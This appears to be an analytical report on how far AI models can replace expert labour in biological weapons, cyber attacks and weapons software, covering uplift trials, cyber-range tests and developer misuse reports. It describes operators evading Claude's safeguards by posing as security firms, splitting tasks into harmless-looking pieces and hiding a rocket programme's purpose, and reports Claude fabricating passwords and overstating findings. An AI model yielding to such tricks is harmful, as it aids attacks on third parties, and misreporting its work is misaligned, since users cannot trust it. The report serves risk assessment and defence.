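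Another version of the test is relevant to whether several copies could build on each other's work. Each model received eight graded reports from attempts by an older model, Mythos Preview, and had to improve on them. It also had 24 hours of computing time instead of two, and two million tokens instead of one million. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, whereas earlier models had gained little or nothing on one of the prediction scores. Copies can therefore build on earlier work when someone tells them how well each attempt did. The test doesn't show how much of the gain came from the reports, because the models also had more time and tokens.

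In a second test from Dyno, models predicted which altered versions of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly. Mythos 5.1, using only its general knowledge, did better than ESM-2, a model built for proteins. Dyno's test has no human scores, so it can't show whether Mythos 5.1 matches a human specialist.

### Novices in a laboratory

Plans and predictions don't test manual skill, the lack of which did much to slow past programmes. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this skill in 153 people at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Each person could attend 39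 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

This is an *uplift trial*, an experiment that compares people who use a model with people who use a weaker one or none. The participants worked alone, with a harmless virus, on five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. They had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The AI models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

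The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Measure | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks: assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All three core tasks: predicted by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| All three core tasks: actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |
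| Growing cells: everyone | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Growing cells: people who attended at least 35 sessions | 62.5% | 79.7% |

Only five people in the internet group and four in the AI group completed the core tasks. Both the researchers and the forecasters had expected AI to more than double the success rate. The one fairly clear benefit was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Even that difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance among all participants, but met it among regular attenders.

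So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial like theirs would have detected it only about 36% of the time. They later combined the results of all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with some harm, no effect or a substantial benefit, but it makes a tenfold benefit very unlikely for novices using those AI models.

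Counting only finished tasks also misses partial progress. When the researchers broke four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI seems to have helped people start the tasks and get further, though often not finish. More of them might have finished with a longer deadline.

By mid-2025, leading models beat experts on written questions about laboratory methods, yet they gave novices little help in practice. Specialists write such questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. In the DNA task, the models often suggested the wrong sequences or materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner, but was no more likely to ask for the right ones.

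Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description, as MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of tacit knowledge would predict. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, despite having no teacher and at most 156 hours in the laboratory. Biologists usually learn this skill from an experienced colleague, and the researchers had expected it to be hard. The result counts against the strongest claims about tacit knowledge, and some laboratory skills may be less of a barrier than is commonly thought. Vector's virologists needed five years, but their work was much more specialised.

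Results were very different for tasks done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of such tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. Experts with only the internet had done four of the sets, and novices with AI beat them on three. Models working alone often did better still, so the novices sometimes made the results worse.

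A person can copy a model's answer into a computer but has to carry out a laboratory procedure by hand. The two studies used different people, tasks and measures, so comparing them gives only a rough guide. Still, the contrast between them supports the idea that AI will replace desk specialists sooner than skilled laboratory workers. In desk work, a programme might do best to let the AI copies work with little help from junior staff.

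The laboratory trial is weaker evidence about a weapons programme than about someone working alone, because a programme would employ people who already have laboratory skills and can spot bad advice. The people Anthropic reported blocking in September 2026 over possible biological weapons work were scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. However, Hong and colleagues made the work easier than a real project by providing a fully equipped laboratory, simplifying some tasks and not requiring participants to join the steps into one process.

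The models in the trial are also more than a year old. They came from the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived near the end of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that a leading model could do. Repeating the trial with current models, or with software that guides people through laboratory work, could give a different result.

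### Why Anthropic says the experts are still needed

Anthropic gave four reasons for placing Mythos 5.1 below CB-2:

- It rarely had new ideas. It recombined published work well, but specialists and generalists alike said it gave them no ideas they lacked.
- Its strategic judgement was poor. It accepted the user's way of framing a problem and overlooked how errors add up over a long project.
- It sometimes misreported what papers had found. It almost never invented a citation, but only someone who knew the field would notice the misreported findings.
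- It didn't know how precise to be. It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and wrote plans that ignored limits on staff and laboratory space.

Better prompting and software reduced some of these faults, but the lack of ideas and gaps in knowledge remained. Later in September, Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of them and also placed it below CB-2.

Anthropic relied heavily on people's judgement in its decision about Mythos 5.1 because it believed that short automated tests can miss much of what makes a model useful in real research. It admitted some uncertainty because it suspected that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version that most of the experts had used, which could make the released model look less capable than it was. It also applied stricter biology safeguards than it had used for weaker models, although it had not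 found that Mythos 5.1 crossed the threshold.

The evidence supports the decision reasonably well. Results from the red team, the fellows and the planning exercise all showed that expertise still helped people get good work out of the model. The results differ on how much it helped, and the generalists' plans were close enough to the specialists' to suggest that the remaining gap could be small for some problems.

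### Weak points in the tests

With three chemists, one person's opinion can change the summary. Two scores of 3 and one of 0 have a median of 3 and an average of 2, which represent quite different levels of help. A small panel can also miss rare but important opinions. If one qualified expert in ten would give the model a 4, a panel of ten would have a 35% chance of including no such expert. The chemist who gave the 0 may also have had a harder problem or less skill with the model, in which case the score would partly measure how the model was used.

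The computing budgets were small too. In the standard RNA test, each attempt had a budget of one million tokens, which would cost at most $50 at Fable 5's launch price of $50 per million output tokens. People could spend two to three hours on the problem. At Epoch AI's pay range for software engineers, that time would cost $100 to $300, enough to buy two to six million tokens, and specialists in this field may well earn more. The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, or 130,000 times the budget for one attempt.

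More tokens don't always help, and the model may have finished before using them all. Anthropic could settle this by publishing scores at several token budgets. If the score stopped rising at one million tokens, the test would fairly measure the model's limit, but if it was still rising at ten million, the published result would understate what a well-funded programme could get.

Outsiders have also had little chance to check the conclusion. Frontier Design Group and Dyno each ran or graded one part of the testing with Anthropic, but Anthropic has not published any outside organisation's judgement of whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-2. It has involved outsiders in this area before. The table of contents of its system card for an earlier model lists red teaming with CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

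Automated AI research gets more outside scrutiny. Before Mythos 5.2 was released, METR (2026) tested its ability to do such research, with access to the model and some information from Anthropic. METR wrote the first draft of the published summary, and Anthropic could edit it before METR approved the final text. An outside group could do something similar for biology by reading the full ratings and questioning the experts, without repeating every trial.

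Some details of biological tests are kept secret with reason, because a full account of where a model succeeds could help people trying to make weapons. An outside assessor could see the details in confidence and publish only a conclusion. Without such a review, the public has to trust the developer's reading of evidence that depends mainly on opinion, and the developer has a commercial interest in releasing its models.

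Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel. He expects that a model will eventually improve sharply or that someone will find a way around its usual failures, and he doubts these methods would give warning. His worry is plausible because the tests show how well a few people used the model in a short period before its release, and users may learn to get much more from it over the following months.

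### One assistant or hundreds

In nearly all of these tests, a person or small team worked with one assistant. The tests help show whether a model can do an expert's work, but they provide almost no evidence about how much more a programme could do with hundreds of copies. Even in the laboratory trial, the heaviest user used only 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks, about a third of what one copy can write in a day. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, but the range of use was far too narrow to draw conclusions about a large team of copies.

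More copies could probably correct some of the faults the experts found. One could compare each statement about a paper with the paper itself, another could recalculate every quantity, and a third could check the plan against the available staff and equipment. The reviewing copies in the Bun project did similar work.

The lack of ideas may be harder to fix. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 settled on the same design however they prompted it. If every copy does this, 500 copies will mostly produce the same design. They could add detail and look for faults, but a team that needed a different approach would still depend on a person, or perhaps a different model, to suggest one.

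A direct test would give three groups of generalists the same harmless research problem. One group would work with a single copy of the AI, one with several hundred copies, and one with a human specialist. Independent experts would grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them, and a laboratory would then try to carry them out. If the group with several hundred copies matched the group with the specialist, but the group with one copy did not, the extra copies would have made up for a gap in expertise.

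## Tests of cyber attack skill

Extra copies should help most in cyber work, because much of it needs no laboratory. A copy can test its own ideas on a computer, and software can detect many kinds of success, such as a program crashing or a protected file opening. An operator can also have copies search thousands of programs and networks at once.

Some parts of an attack still take time however many copies work on it. To get in, attackers may have to wait for an employee to make a mistake. They also need to know which of an organisation's machines hold what they want, and that information may exist only inside the network. If they want to stay hidden for months, they can't try everything at once, because failed attempts attract attention. An attack on a power station's machinery depends on how that station works, and the attackers may need the same equipment to practise on.

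### Long simulated attacks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before and after their release. One of its measures is the length of task a model can finish, counted in the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months for the best models. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or nearly a sixfold increase each year.

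Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did better than even the faster trend predicted. Six of AISI's tasks would take an expert about 8 to 12 hours each, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so AISI would need longer tasks to find the model's limit. The human times are rough because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and it had few timings for the longest six. Each task also tests a narrow skill and so doesn't measure how well a model can combine many skills, as a real attack requires.

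To test the combination, AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks that a model must work through from start to finish. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a range with 32 steps and about 20 machines, would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In both ranges, the model starts with access to the network, and nobody defends the network.

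### What a larger token budget buys

A long attack is like the imagined project that depended on 20 right decisions, because one failure can end it. A model that got each of 32 steps right 90% of the time would finish only 3% of the time, but a second, independent try at each failed step would raise that to 72%. A larger token budget allows such retries, as well as more reasoning before each step.

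AISI's results fit this pattern. AISI normally allows only 2.5 million tokens for each short task, because without a cap the models succeed too often for it to calculate a task length. GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest tasks within the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt without the cap. On The Last Ones, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens. Models completed more steps as they used more tokens, and the newest models gained the most. AISI thinks performance would probably have kept improving beyond that budget.

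Money can therefore buy better work from the same model, as well as more of it. AISI's range results come closer to what a well-funded programme could achieve than the results of the RNA test, which had a much smaller budget.

An operator could also divide 100 million tokens among 40 copies, giving each 2.5 million. That would suit a search for flaws in 40 separate programs. For a single chain of 32 steps, one long attempt is probably better, unless the copies can take over from one another. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a model that saved time and money by using the progress a different model had already made against a target. Copies may therefore be able to continue one another's work.

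### The Zero Energy range

AISI wanted its next range, Zero Energy, to stay difficult for some time. It spent five months building the network of an imaginary company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate weak route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models got in without human help in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the time and cost.

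| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI could fit 12 runs into the four days only by running several copies at once.

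Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true success rate above about 78%, and all 12 were on a single network. Irregular, a security company, ran a broader test with OpenAI using challenges based on real systems, which it describes in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-6 Astra, which beat Zero Energy in every attempt, solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

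The $168 cost of a run would cover about two or three hours of a software engineer's time at Epoch AI's rates. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones, so a human expert would probably need more than 20 hours for it, which would cost at least $1,000 to $2,000. On that assumption, GPT-6.2 Astra did the work for a sixth of the price or less. The invented criminal group with $5 million a year could pay for nearly 30,000 such runs, which would replace at least 600,000 hours of expert work, or nearly 300 people working full time. Real targets would differ from one another and from the range, so the group could not count on every run producing a break-in.

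Model quality mattered more than the number of copies. GPT-5.6 Sol came out in July, only two months before GPT-6 Astra, and never broke in. AISI says Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, but an operator who repeated the same attempt could have paid for many failed runs.

According to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the two Astra models did "original and experimental security research", which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. Anthropic's biologists, by contrast, said that Mythos 5.1 gave them no ideas they did not already have. The difference may be that a model can test an idea on a computer network and see at once whether it works, so it can discard bad ideas without an expert's help.

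### Ratings by the developers

OpenAI has a threshold for cyber attack skill that resembles Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that a model reaches the "Critical" level if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human intervention.
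- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against well-protected targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

A model that met the second condition could do much of the work of a senior attacker, including the planning. Neither of OpenAI's conditions requires the model to avoid detection. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level (*Safety overview*, 2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the November system card for GPT-6.2 Astra gives that model the same rating, and that AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support the rating. OpenAI has thus concluded that its models can attack well-protected systems without an expert's guidance, while Anthropic still judges that its models cannot replace the experts behind novel biological weapons.

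Anthropic's models also improved during the autumn. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes that model and Fable 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber skills of any models it had released by then, matching or exceeding Mythos 5 across its internal tests.

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests, so its results do not describe what an ordinary customer can do. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards, and only security users it has approved can use a version that refuses fewer requests. These restrictions may delay misuse for a limited time. *OpenAI cracks the hardest "hacker exam" in five hours* (Chen, 2026), a Chinese news report, cites an AISI estimate that open-weight models usually trail the best models by four to six months, so a model of similar skill may be available without safeguards in 2027.

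### What live defenders would change

Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no staff watched the network or responded to the intruder. The results therefore can't show whether the models would have avoided detection, kept their access or done real damage. The range is also smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but also less to search. A mistake in the setup gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though they still had no login credentials. AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because it thinks the models can probably do more than this one range required.

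Live defenders would reduce the value of repeated attempts. When nobody is watching, a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, like Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten independent tries. Now suppose that defenders notice some failures and shut the attacker out for good. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and d the chance that a failed attempt gets the attacker shut out. The attacker either succeeds at once or, with probability (1 − q)(1 − d), fails unnoticed and faces the same odds again. With no limit on the number of attempts, the overall chance of success S is:

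S = q + (1 − q)(1 − d) × S

which gives

S = q ÷ (1 − (1 − q)(1 − d))

If q is 0.3 and d is 0.5 (an invented figure), S is only 46%, and extra copies cannot raise it. A criminal group shut out of one company can move on to another, but an intelligence service that wants the files of one particular weapons laboratory cannot switch targets. Good defenders can therefore do much more to limit what the intelligence service gains from extra copies.

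RAND argues that tests should include active defenders, and AISI plans to add active defences to its ranges. In the next version of Zero Energy, AISI will also test starting points outside and inside the network separately.

Many real networks are easier to enter than a range that specialists have spent months securing. Peter Haigh, an NCSC official quoted by Chen, thinks the latest models could, and probably would, break into some British company networks, given the level of security his agency usually sees. Security tests over the summer also provided some evidence by accident when models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, mostly by basic means, as Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

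### A discovery in cryptography

Cryptanalysts look for weaknesses in the mathematics behind encryption, and few people can do this work at the highest level. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses had always been in the underlying mathematics.

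Anthropic had announced smaller results in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected a system in use. The HAWK research took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

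The HAWK result is easier for others to check than the AES result. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone can run the HAWK attack against a weaker version of the scheme and see within hours whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result only makes an existing kind of attack faster, which is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof can help, but human experts often still have to check that it proves the right statement. Copies could therefore produce claims of this kind faster than specialists can assess them.

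In their December announcement, the two companies said that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new American post-quantum standards, which should withstand future quantum computers. They did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had already told the US government about the weaknesses. In Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), three US agencies say that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" to the cryptography concerned.

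The NCSC gave a similar assessment. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, who called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in use. He saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, which he thought would remain "the domain of national security".

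This is strong evidence that AI can contribute to rare specialist work, because two companies made such discoveries separately and a government agency confirmed the result. It is weak evidence about the numbers involved, because the companies have not disclosed how many copies they ran, what the work cost or how much their own researchers contributed.

Anthropic and OpenAI also note that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research. A state with its own frontier developer might find the same weaknesses and tell nobody. If the weaknesses affect encryption, the state could read messages it recorded years earlier, because changing the algorithm later protects only new messages. A weapons programme might obtain foreign technical documents this way.

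### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The same copies can also find and repair flaws. Software makers have some advantages over attackers, since they have the full source code and can search it before release. A single repair then protects every user who installs it. Defenders can use models to rehearse attacks. AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection* describes a system, built by a US national laboratory with Anthropic, that cut the time needed to reproduce a complex attack from weeks to hours.

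Software makers are already fixing far more flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, fixed more than 1,000 in October. Large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update. At that point, experts had not seen a matching rise in attackers' use of flaws. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), none of the weaknesses involved was new.

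Attackers can keep using old flaws because many organisations are slow to install repairs. The number of repairs shows how fast developers work, but users stay exposed until they install them. Suppose a developer needs ten days to write a repair and a customer takes another 30 to install it. If AI copies cut the writing to one day, the customer's exposure falls only from 40 days to 31. Publishing the repair also reveals where the flaw was, and attackers can set AI copies to study every new update.

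The NCSC now advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, but a hospital may first need to check that an update won't disrupt its equipment, and some old systems no longer get updates. More copies of the AI could speed up the checking, but a manager would still have to approve the interruption or replace an old machine.

Dave Chismon, another senior NCSC official, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because defenders cannot use it as freely. If a defender's AI agent crashes a server, it disrupts the defender's own business, whereas an attacker may not care about a crash. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies shared the concern in August, warning organisations that they had only months to prepare.

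The evidence so far suggests that attackers will gain most against organisations that update slowly, while defenders will do better with widely used software that updates itself. The move to post-quantum encryption shows how large that difference can be. Whitehouse says this encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, and people with automatic updates will get it without doing anything. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to need several more years to move their own systems, and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The NCSC's deadline for other organisations' highest-priority systems is still the end of 2030.

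## What recorded misuse shows

Several AI companies publish reports on the misuse they detect among their customers. Unlike tests, which show what a model can do on a task set by researchers, these cases involve real attackers and real targets, so they are the most direct evidence of how much skilled labour AI has already replaced.

### A campaign that needed few human decisions

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had got into a handful of them.

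The operators had built software that divided each attack into small tasks and gave them to instances of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the instances did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. People chose the targets and decided when to move from looking for weaknesses to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and which data to take. Anthropic estimated that people made "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign", as quoted in breached.company's *Anthropic exposes first AI-orchestrated cyber espionage*.

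In one example Anthropic gives, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to 20 minutes. People therefore contributed about 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples. An operator who spent ten minutes on approvals for every four hours of AI work could in principle supervise 24 break-ins at once.

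The overall estimate implies a smaller gain. If people still had to do 10 to 20% of the work, then by Amdahl's law the same staff could handle at most five to ten times as many break-ins. Even that limit assumes that people would otherwise have done everything Claude did, including its wasted effort. Anthropic estimated the shares from the speed, volume and pattern of requests. It had no record of the hours the operators spent away from Claude, when they may have been building their software or studying targets.

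Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It gave the operators passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so they had to check its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The campaign's operators had to trick Claude by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and by giving it tasks that looked harmless on their own. They could have told a fully obedient model the purpose of the whole operation, which would probably have helped the instances work together.

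### Spies, criminals and students

Anthropic's next large collection of cases, its September 2026 threat report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes a Russian-speaking espionage operator whose activity fits public reporting on the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents prepared the infrastructure, sent deceptive emails, and extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security products detected the operator's software, agents rebuilt it until it went undetected. The human operator chose each target but otherwise stepped in mainly to improve the agents' instructions.

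Some of the stolen material was useful for making weapons. The operator copied a company's complete development kit for a drone vision system, then spent several days working out the system's design, parts and suppliers. Cyber labour can therefore reduce a weapons programme's need for its own engineers by supplying work stolen from others.

The criminal cases involved suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate later collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. The people directing such attacks often did not understand the victims' systems and left the details to the AI.

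Another group, which included two undergraduates studying computing at a Chinese university, targeted about 50 organisations. It ran "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many others. Thirteen agents collected foreign military and government material on a schedule, and a search for software flaws continued while the operators were away. One part of that search produced more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month. The students were not complete beginners, since one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive cyber operations.

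Anthropic concludes that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between well-resourced state operations and individuals. The best support for this is the case of a lone French-speaking activist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. The activist pursued 42 targets and got into at least 14, using stolen access to AI services for a month. Anthropic says such a campaign would have required many skilled operators even a year earlier.

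That judgement is plausible, but Anthropic does not compare the campaign with similar ones conducted without AI. Criminals scanned the internet for weak targets before they had language models, and none of the operations depended on a wholly new technique. An individual who takes whatever is easy to steal has a simpler job than an intelligence service that must reach a particular ministry. AI may have closed much of the gap between them in the volume of attacks, but not in the ability to reach difficult targets.

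Several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step, so more autonomy did not always mean more harm. Across the cases, people still chose targets, reviewed results and decided how to profit. Anthropic expects AI to help attackers mainly by lowering the cost of each attack, so that less valuable targets become worth pursuing.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

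*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

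The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise, but Guru and colleagues also saw more people with low or moderate skills using Claude inside networks they had already entered.

Technical skill predicted risk only weakly. Its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, so skill accounted for only about 8% of the variation. The number of different attack techniques an account used predicted risk no better. Guru and colleagues conclude that high-risk actors are now distinguished from low-risk ones by *orchestration*, meaning how well someone sets up agents to carry out the stages of an attack by themselves.

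The statistics support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The researchers classified activity with a standard catalogue of attack techniques that has no category for orchestration, so they could not count how many of the 832 accounts used it. Their main example is the 2025 espionage campaign, which received the maximum risk score of 100 even though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts. The strongest marker they could measure was the use of Claude to move from machine to machine inside a victim's network. Only 54 accounts did this, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

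The weak link with skill may also reflect who gets caught. Suppose 100 skilled and 100 unskilled attackers misuse a model, and the company catches ten of the skilled ones and 50 of the unskilled. Unskilled attackers would make up 83% of the known cases but only half of all cases. The ten skilled attackers who were caught would also be those who had made mistakes, so they might look less dangerous than the 90 who escaped.

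If orchestration matters most, the shortage may move from skilled hackers to people who can organise AI agents. Jarred Sumner organised them on Bun, and OpenAI's staff did so on the Navier–Stokes problem. But the software that organises agents can be copied too. According to Anthropic, several attackers in the September report used free public tools that reproduce much of what the 2025 espionage group had built for itself.

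### Software engineers for a rocket programme

The September report also describes six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The Yemeni case is the closest known example of copies replacing staff in a weapons programme. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and a family of other missiles. It used Claude Code "in place of human software engineers" to develop the software that steers and stabilises these weapons. The group managed several instances at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

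Claude's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests. Others got through because the group hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. More copies of Claude could have suggested more explanations, but the group would still have needed another launch to test them. Anthropic has no evidence that the group ever had a working weapon in service.

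The group used several instances, far fewer than the thousands in the argument about AI copies, and they did not replace its weapons specialists. In all the weapons-development cases, the users already knew the hardware and had access to it, but they were short of people to write the software. Software engineers are plentiful in most countries, but an armed group in northern Yemen may find them as hard to recruit as nuclear designers. A model can therefore relieve a local shortage without matching the world's best experts.

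In the other cases, too, Claude did the work of a programme's ordinary staff:

- Freelancers in Russia used it to write software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets and detonate without human approval. They tested parts of the system on real electronics.
- A user in China, probably linked to a defence manufacturer, produced a proposal of more than 200 pages for a system to intercept torpedoes, and had Claude criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer would.
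- A Chinese defence researcher built about 16 software modules for planning attacks on air defences, and later set the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan.
- A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for suppliers and write to them. The emails hid who would use the goods, and some of the purchases were meant to get round European trade controls.
- The head of a three-person team in China used it to research foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers, and to write briefings for senior officials.

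A programme that gives such work to Claude has fewer employees who could expose it, but Anthropic then holds a record, and such records revealed these cases. Procurement was especially hard to detect because each request, such as asking for a price, looked like normal business.

Anthropic banned the accounts but could not take back what the users had already produced. The Yemeni group had built simulation software that worked without Claude, and the Chinese researcher was also running another model on an internal network. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives.

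### Five cases in biology

The users in the five biology cases were working scientists. Anthropic withholds their names, institutions and countries, and does not claim that they meant harm. It included the cases because the research could have supported biological weapons and the users had bypassed the company's access restrictions.

| Subject | User | Help from Claude | Effect of the safeguards |
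|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Researchers planning work at a military institute | A grant application, and later editing | Blocked the application but not the later editing |
| Bird flu | A researcher with a credible institutional background | Study design, data analysis and writing | Limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A customer of a reseller, for a state-associated laboratory | A complete grant application | Did not block it |
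| Venom toxins | A state-supported researcher | A catalogue of toxins and software to redesign them | Blocked little |
| Other toxins and a viral protein | A researcher on a national programme | Computer redesign and progress reports | Blocked little |

Anthropic's classifiers stopped much less of the research that could have led to biological weapons than the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) suggests, though the company did ban accounts. In the toxin cases this was deliberate, because the classifiers mainly restrict information that could help a novice make a known weapon with catastrophic potential. They are not meant to stop specialists from studying new compounds, most of which could also lead to medicines.

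The amount of help varied greatly. The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but Anthropic judged the help mainly clerical. In the orthopoxvirus case, Claude Opus 5 wrote the entire application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and contingency plans. A senior scientist would normally do much of that work. The classifiers allowed the application because it proposed to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one.

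Anthropic does not say whether the hypothesis was any good, so the case does not show whether Claude replaced a specialist's judgement or, as in the trials of Mythos 5.2, only saved time.

### Why intent stayed open

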